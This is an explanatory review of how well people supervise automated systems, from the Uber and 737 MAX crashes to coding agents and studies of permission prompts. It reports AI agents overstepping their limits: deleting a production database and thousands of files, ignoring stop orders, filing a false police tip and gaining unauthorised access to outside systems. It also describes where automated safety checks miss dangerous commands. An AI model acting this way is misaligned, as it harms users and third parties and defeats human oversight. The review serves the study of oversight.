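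The NTSB calculated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The lower figure is slightly cautious, because the investigators seem to have subtracted the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the 3.9 seconds left after the curve, but in that time a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at full speed. The distances in the report imply that a driver who saw the pedestrian as the car left the curve could have waited just over two and a half seconds before braking hard. But having enough time doesn't guarantee a response, as the drivers on the Swedish test track showed.

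The software gave the supervisor almost no help. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over, but it didn't alert her when the delay began. If the hardest braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even the simplest human reaction.

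Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged a similar scene with a dummy on a closed course, the same model of car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply. This is good evidence for Inagaki's view that a machine should brake when the driver has failed to.

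The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. One case can't establish that, because someone who watches television at work may simply be breaking the rules. But the problem clearly went beyond one careless employee. Uber had caught 18 other supervisors breaking its phone rule in less than a year, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars.

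Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two and added a camera that alerted the second person if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 (Lion Air flight 610) and in Ethiopia in March 2019 (Ethiopian Airlines flight 302), killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. An automatic function called MCAS responded by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

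The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both flights using the preliminary accident reports. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew brought it back up. MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly towards the end.

On the Ethiopian flight, the captain started to correct the first push about three seconds after it ended. After the second push, the pilots discussed the switches that cut power to the tail's electric motor and, judging from the flight data, used them. This stopped MCAS, but the tail was still set to push the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the motor apparently had power again and the pilots made two brief corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS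 pushed the nose down again.

Both crews could react quickly. The Lion Air pilots had minutes to respond but never used the switches that would have permanently stopped MCAS, which suggests they did not understand the problem. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots seem to have used the right switches, but then struggled to carry out the recovery because the aircraft was hard to control even with MCAS off.

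Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and act immediately to correct it, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. It therefore classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and that rating set the safety standard the system had to meet.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the only fault it simulated was the movement of the tail. A real sensor failure also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of an impending stall. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots. This was a serious flaw in the test, because the pilots on the accident flights had to work out which of several symptoms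 mattered most.

On the flight before the crash, a different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They noticed that the nose kept going down by itself, cut power to the motor and adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. A crew could therefore solve the problem in the air. But this success is well known only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight, so nobody can use these three flights to estimate how often crews would have coped.

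### Patriot missiles in 2003

In automatic mode, the American Patriot air-defence system fires at a target unless its operators veto the launch, and they may have only seconds to do so. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery, and that the aircraft had not returned the signal that identifies it as friendly. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

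A minute was enough time for the operators to decide whether to press a button, but they misunderstood the situation because they believed a wrong label and had little else to judge by. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

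That recommendation carries a risk. More time for the operators to think would have helped the Tornado's crew, but a Patriot crew that holds fire against a real missile may be killed by it. Better identification of aircraft would help in both cases.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its trading software cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an order settling its case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

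According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders set off an old program on that server. The program no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, about 1,500 a second.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent all of this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails with an error message that named the old program. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them, so the problem went unnoticed for almost an hour and a half.

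After the market opened, senior staff noticed that one of the firm's accounts was filling up with shares. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Technicians then looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made matters worse, because those servers then started to run the old program too. A quicker response based on the same wrong diagnosis would not have helped.

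Staff could have disconnected the system without diagnosing the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do so. The system normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and stopping it would have disrupted customers' orders. Without a rule made in advance, staff had to weigh that certain disruption against a fault they did not yet understand.

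An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without requiring a decision from them. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about a second. The main argument against such a tight limit is that it could interrupt normal trading, and the SEC does not say how often that would have happened.

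### The flash crash and automatic pauses

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The program at the centre of it followed its instructions, whereas Knight's software was faulty. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the official documents. The details below come from an account of the findings in the trade publication FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

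At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another, which increased the trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The rule relied on trading volume to indicate whether there were plenty of buyers, but the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly.

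Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The index fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. A person watching the fund's program would have had nearly 15 minutes to question its rule, but almost no time to respond to the steepest part of the fall.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise. The timing is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, although a single case is limited evidence. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so an end to its selling can't explain the recovery.

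The five-second pause could work because it gave buyers' orders time to arrive and trading programs time to reset. It didn't require anyone to work out what was wrong with the market, which few people could do in that time.

Traders in individual shares had longer to think, but that didn't solve their problem. Many firms' trading programs had shut down automatically, and their staff had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades later, and whether some disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some traded by hand but could handle only a few companies' shares at a time. Others stopped trading, and with so few buyers and sellers left, a few shares traded at a penny or at $100,000.

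Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many firms stopped at once, the market lost the buyers who would normally have limited the fall. The driverless cars in San Francisco caused a similar problem when they all stopped to request help. A default that is safe for one machine may therefore be unsafe when many machines follow it at the same time.

Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone at once. In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) explains that a system called "limit up-limit down" (LULD) later replaced these halts. It blocks trades outside a set price range but lets trading continue within it. According to the LULD Plan,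 which contains the system's rules, the SEC approved the system as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019.

Separate circuit breakers cover the whole market, but none tripped during the flash crash because the overall fall wasn't large enough. Under the current rules set out by the SEC, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%, unless it is nearly the end of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

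These halts came into use in March 2020, when share prices plunged at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed them, concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Their effect remains uncertain because nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without them.

A circuit breaker lets people set the rule for stopping beforehand, when they have time to argue about it. The fifteen-minute halt also gives traders a realistic chance to find out what has happened. Circuit breakers work for a stock market partly because the exchange controls all its trading and can measure a price fall exactly. The equivalent of a 7% fall is harder to define for a program that edits files or sends messages.

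### AI agents that deleted data

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. This was the live database that customers used for their bookings. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it ran into a problem with login credentials and deleted the database in an attempt to fix it.

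Under the response times assumed earlier, a supervisor who is watching the screen would have about an 84% chance of responding within nine seconds. That figure is much too high here because it applies only if the trouble is visible from the first second, and a single command can erase a database at once. A supervisor would have had to recognise the command as dangerous before the agent ran it.

The PocketOS agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible steps without explicit permission, so a person was nominally in the loop. But the agent was still able to delete the database without anyone's approval. An instruction to ask first works only if the agent follows it, whereas a database that required a person to confirm every deletion would have blocked the command even if the agent ignored its instructions.

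Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, later asked the agent to explain its actions, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list shows that the model had access to the rules, but it is poor evidence of why the model broke them, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

PocketOS recovered its data two days later, which did more to limit the damage than any supervisor could have done in nine seconds.

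TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that another coding agent, Claude Code, had allegedly deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The story is based on one Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so the numbers are uncertain. If they are right, the agent deleted an average of 468 files a second. At that rate, a supervisor who took 5 seconds to stop it would have lost about 2,300 files, and one who took 30 seconds about 14,000.

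Both supervisors would still have saved most of the files, 95% in the first case and 71% in the second. A late stop can prevent much of the damage when it builds up gradually, but none of it when a single command does it all. Designers could therefore make human intervention more useful by having agents delete files in small batches or move them to a folder from which the owner can restore them.

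Stopping an agent also requires a control that works. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, wrote on social media that an agent called OpenClaw had started deleting her email, although she had told it to check with her before acting. She noticed and told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer that hosted it.

By this account, which comes from Yue alone, she noticed the problem, understood it and decided correctly, and failed only at the last stage. Her order to stop was another message for the agent to read, like the instruction it had already failed to follow. A stop button that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox would not depend on how the agent interprets a message.

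### Failures that nobody saw for months

In July 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the incident took two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called unacceptable. With detection that slow, a better stop button would have made no difference. The tip seems to have done little damage, since it was marked as spam.

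Here the failure was entirely one of noticing. If nobody is looking, shortening the response from 30 seconds to 5 changes nothing.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in late July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One went undetected for months. Anthropic builds these models and has more expertise in monitoring them than most of its customers, so a small business using an agent might well take longer to discover a similar incident.

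People quickly notice when an agent destroys their own work. PocketOS's customers lost access to their bookings, and Yue could watch her messages disappear. When the harm falls on a stranger, as it did in Philadelphia, the agent's user may see nothing wrong, and the stranger may not know an AI agent was involved. Fast, visible accidents are therefore more likely to reach the news than slow, hidden ones, so anyone relying on a collection of news reports will probably overestimate how much of the problem is reaction speed.

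## Studies of people supervising AI agents

Experimenters can plant mistakes in an agent's work and measure how often supervisors miss them. The largest such experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with the agent in a test environment, approving or refusing its requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

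Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, and it blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

The decline over a session looks like approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result, though, because even the testers who met the dangerous command early approved it about five times in six. Perhaps the testers brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, where most prompts are harmless.

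Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may make up a larger share of the testers who had already answered 50 prompts.

The experiment probably understates how well people would do with their own files. The testers had nothing to lose in an environment that existed only for the study, so they may reasonably have been less careful. This did not affect the automated check, so the comparison favours the check. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and users at home may have become less careful after months of harmless prompts.

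Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the result when it announced that the check would replace permission prompts by default on several of its plans. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for a modest bias to explain.

The published totals also show how far the two kinds of review overlap.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
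|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, so a second reviewer of this kind adds very little.

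### What the automated check misses

A check's false alarms matter too, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier two-stage version, in which a fast first stage blocked anything doubtful and a slower second stage rechecked what the first had blocked. Of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' work, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

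The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect the decision. Anthropic tested it on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't mean agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users are the best judges of what they meant, so they can help most with the kind of judgment the check is worst at.

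Some of those 52 actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so people can catch actions that the check misses. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means about 40 needless blocks for every dangerous action. That would be intolerable in a car that braked by itself, but a blocked coding agent usually looks for another way to do the job, so a false alarm does little harm. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, however, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to take over unprepared, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

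Records of real use also favour the automated check, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those with access to important live systems may have preferred manual approval. If so, there were more opportunities for serious damage in the manual sessions.

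Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to anything they could seriously harm, a protection that works even when both the person and the check miss the danger.

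### Asking people less often

If too many prompts make people careless, one remedy is to ask only about the actions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommended this to the US government, and describes approval of every action as "already showing strain".

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of reducing the prompts. In a simulation, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

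One group had to approve each action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
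|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person's own rules apply | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with about 8 in the first, but blocked no more overreach. The difference between 59.6% and 53.9% could easily be due to chance. Screening therefore reduced interruptions without making people better at judging the remaining prompts.

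People who set their own rules did worst, mainly because they put off most of the decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under these rules, people had approved 133.

One possible reason is that the most cautious people chose "never" and so saw no prompts, which would leave more permissive people to answer them. This might explain part of the result for private data, where 10 of the 35 participants chose "never". It hardly explains the result for spending, where 31 of 35 chose "ask". There, 61% of those asked approved unrequested travel insurance, compared with 35% of the people who were asked about every action. Fatigue doesn't explain the difference either, because people with rules answered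 fewer prompts. Yan's design can't identify the cause. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so those with rules didn't sense that they were less well protected.

Yan's participants blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Nothing real was at stake in either study, so the lack of consequences is unlikely to fully explain Anthropic's low figure. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, written in plain language that named the amount or the recipient, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise a dangerous computer command. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were also overreach, far more than a real user would see.

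Refusing overreach also differs slightly from recognising danger. Nearly everyone in Yan's study approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but many users would welcome such a call.

### Errors that pass the tests

A permission prompt marks a moment when the supervisor should look, but when an agent hands over finished work that seems to run, the supervisor has to decide whether to look at all. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that failed the automatic tests, and in two it contained a silent error that passed them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

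Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. They did some checking beyond the required tests in all but six of these tasks, so most of the misses did not come from blind acceptance.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error without recognising it | 5 |
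| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the error | 28 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a supervisor has to consider what could go wrong with this particular program, and a general reminder to check carefully doesn't identify those problems.

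Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left a silent error in place, and they were hardly more confident when they had fixed one. An employer therefore can't find the bad work by asking supervisors which results they feel unsure about. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so making people spend longer might not help them find more errors.

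Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who regularly gave agents long tasks did no better than those who rarely gave them any.

Halfway through the study, participants learned which of their first three solutions had failed. In the second half they resolved 51% of the silent errors, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks were relevant to the task and they understood the results better, though they were no more likely to make extra checks. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Still, this is more encouraging than Skitka's results with students, who did no better when told to verify a machine's instructions.

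A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Fading alertness alone does not explain so low a rate, because it should have returned participants to roughly their rate before they met the visible error, which was about 39%. Chance or unusually hard tasks probably contributed.

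The tasks were short, and two-thirds contained an error. Like participants in the older experiments, these participants therefore had more reason to be suspicious than most people do at work.

### Watching an agent use the web

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied live supervision. Their 22 participants encountered web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design, known as dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. The researchers compared how often participants avoided each dark pattern when using a page themselves and when supervising an agent they could stop or override.

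People avoided ten of the tricks more often when they supervised the agent than when they used the page themselves. For example, they avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time with the agent and 33% without it. Everyone avoided four other tricks in both conditions, and supervisors did worse on the remaining two. At most about a dozen people encountered each trick in each condition, so the figure for any single trick is rough.

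People avoided more tricks when supervising the agent than when using the pages themselves, but they noticed fewer. They reported no awareness of the manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when using the pages themselves. Supervisors often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This let them avoid a trick without understanding it, but left the task unfinished.

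Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the alternatives, much as the airline pilots in Layton and colleagues' experiment looked at the route the computer had drawn. The screen also divided participants' attention, because it showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

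When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action before responding. This seems to be the opposite of Anthropic's result, possibly because these requests were occasional and concerned a purchase that anyone could understand, whereas a coding agent may ask about dozens of technical commands in an hour.

### Three months of reviewing conversations

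These experiments were all too short to show what oversight is like as a job. In a longer study, Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors through weekly meetings and two workshops as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations for three months.

The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. They also lacked a shared idea of how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Baum and colleagues predicted this difficulty for tasks without a clear right answer.

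Faas and colleagues then made six changes. Tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. The tutors also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect what the tutors had written.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because it let them choose more interesting conversations. That may keep people engaged, but they could then miss errors in dull conversations. Sharing gave the tutors a sense of community, but they remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. The researchers concluded that no interface can compensate if an overseer's corrections don't affect the system's behaviour.

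The study had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it can't show that bored overseers miss more errors. But it suggests that an employer who needs reviewers to stay careful for months should let them see the results of their corrections.

### What people approve in daily use

Outside experiments, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. We can't tell from this rate whether users are careless without knowing how many requests they should have refused. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.9%.

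The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. These rejections show that people read plans and form opinions about them, but many probably mean only that the user wants a different approach, so they aren't evidence that people would spot a dangerous plan. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and it comes when the user is already thinking about the task.

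Individual prompts are often much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a fully alert user couldn't have made an informed decision from it. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything.

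In 80 of the reports, the agent was working with automatic approval. That doesn't prove that automatic approval caused more damage, because the reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Automatic approval is common. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. An automated check gives people who work this way protection where they had almost none, whatever it does for those who still read their prompts.

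People also approve actions for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners examined an agent's requests depended on the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Repeated approval may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline, and the researchers warn designers not to treat it as a lasting preference. A system that learned from a user's approvals on a busy afternoon could grant itself permissions the user never meant to give.

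### Whether experienced users supervise less or differently

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience use it in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

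Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users stop bad actions at the permission prompt and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for older automation, users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. A developer who watches the overall direction of the work might well catch mistakes that don't show in any single command.

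The same figures are also consistent with a decline in supervision, because refusing a command at a prompt is as much an intervention as interrupting. If a new user's turn contains five prompts (an assumed number) and the user refuses 3% of prompts, about 14% of such turns will include a refusal, which is more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt. Total intervention could therefore fall while interruptions rise, so the interruption rate alone can't show whether supervision has declined.

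Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. If their turns last twice as long, they could interrupt twice as many turns without watching any more closely. And users who were careful from the start may be more or less likely than others to reach 750 sessions.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were clearly following the work to some extent. But most of the common reasons concerned getting the job done, and stopping a dangerous action was not among them. The records support the idea that experienced users steer their agents, but provide little evidence about whether they would catch a harmful command in time.

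Both readings are probably true, for different people or for the same person at different times. An experiment could compare new and experienced users by planting the same errors in their agents' work. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that participants with more experience of agents were no better at finding silent errors. That counts against the more optimistic reading, although the sample was small and the errors were in finished code rather than in work that users could interrupt.

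Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure in the cases where it is likely to make a mistake, but an agent that has confidently misread its instructions will not stop to ask.

### Code review after output doubled

Many developers now check an agent's work only after it has finished. At that stage, a colleague can review the proposed change before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Ten months after the order, output per developer had roughly doubled.

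The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated reviewers.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

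By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose by roughly two-thirds, but output grew much faster. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of a much larger set of code changes. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with AI involvement. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same kind of developer in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't be responsible for the entire gap.

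The share of changes that developers at the company later reversed fell slightly, despite the fear that more bad code would get through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are the best evidence so far that a company can review much less code by hand without a sudden fall in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or much of the earlier human review may have caught little that would otherwise have led to a reversal.

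A third possibility is that the errors exist but nobody has found them. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues had no data on security flaws or service failures, and their measures can't detect code that works today but will be hard to maintain. They also studied a company with many new projects and unlimited AI budgets, where reviewing less may have been safer than in an old, tangled system.

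## What the research predicts for overseers of AI agents

Most experiments on people supervising AI agents lasted only hours, so research on older automation is still the best guide to how years of this work will affect supervisors. That research supports five predictions, some much more strongly than others.

### Five predictions and how to test them

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time will start approving them out of habit. In the gauge experiments, people caught far fewer of a machine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. These findings should apply well to people approving an agent's actions, who also see mostly harmless requests and have other work to do. They should apply less well to occasional requests in plain language, such as confirming a purchase,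 because people did examine those. A company could test the prediction by planting fake dangerous requests among the real ones for six months. The prediction would be wrong if reviewers caught as many at the end as at the start.

A veto will not stop harm that is complete within seconds. This follows from the veto formula, and nothing in the records of pilots and drivers suggests that AI users will respond faster than they do. The prediction is very safe for agents that act immediately, but designers can give users of some agents more time to veto, for example by making an email agent hold each message for an hour. A car's steering can't be delayed in this way. The prediction would be wrong if ordinary users regularly stopped single destructive commands within a few seconds of seeing them.

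As agents improve, people will check them less and catch a smaller share of the remaining failures. Many participants in the older experiments missed a failure that occurred only once in a session. Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This trend fits the prediction, but a better agent also needs less correction, so it isn't evidence that they missed more.

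Fewer errors can get through even when a supervisor catches a smaller share of them, provided the agent makes few enough. If an agent makes an error in a share p of its tasks and the supervisor catches a share d of those errors, p(1 − d) of the tasks end with an uncaught error. If p falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and d falls from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors drop from 40 to 8 in every 10,000 tasks. Total harm then falls too, unless people give the better agent such dangerous work that the average uncaught error does at least five times as much harm. An experimenter could test the prediction that people catch a smaller share of a more reliable agent's errors by planting the same errors in the work of a reliable agent and an unreliable one. If people still caught them equally often after several weeks, the prediction would be wrong.

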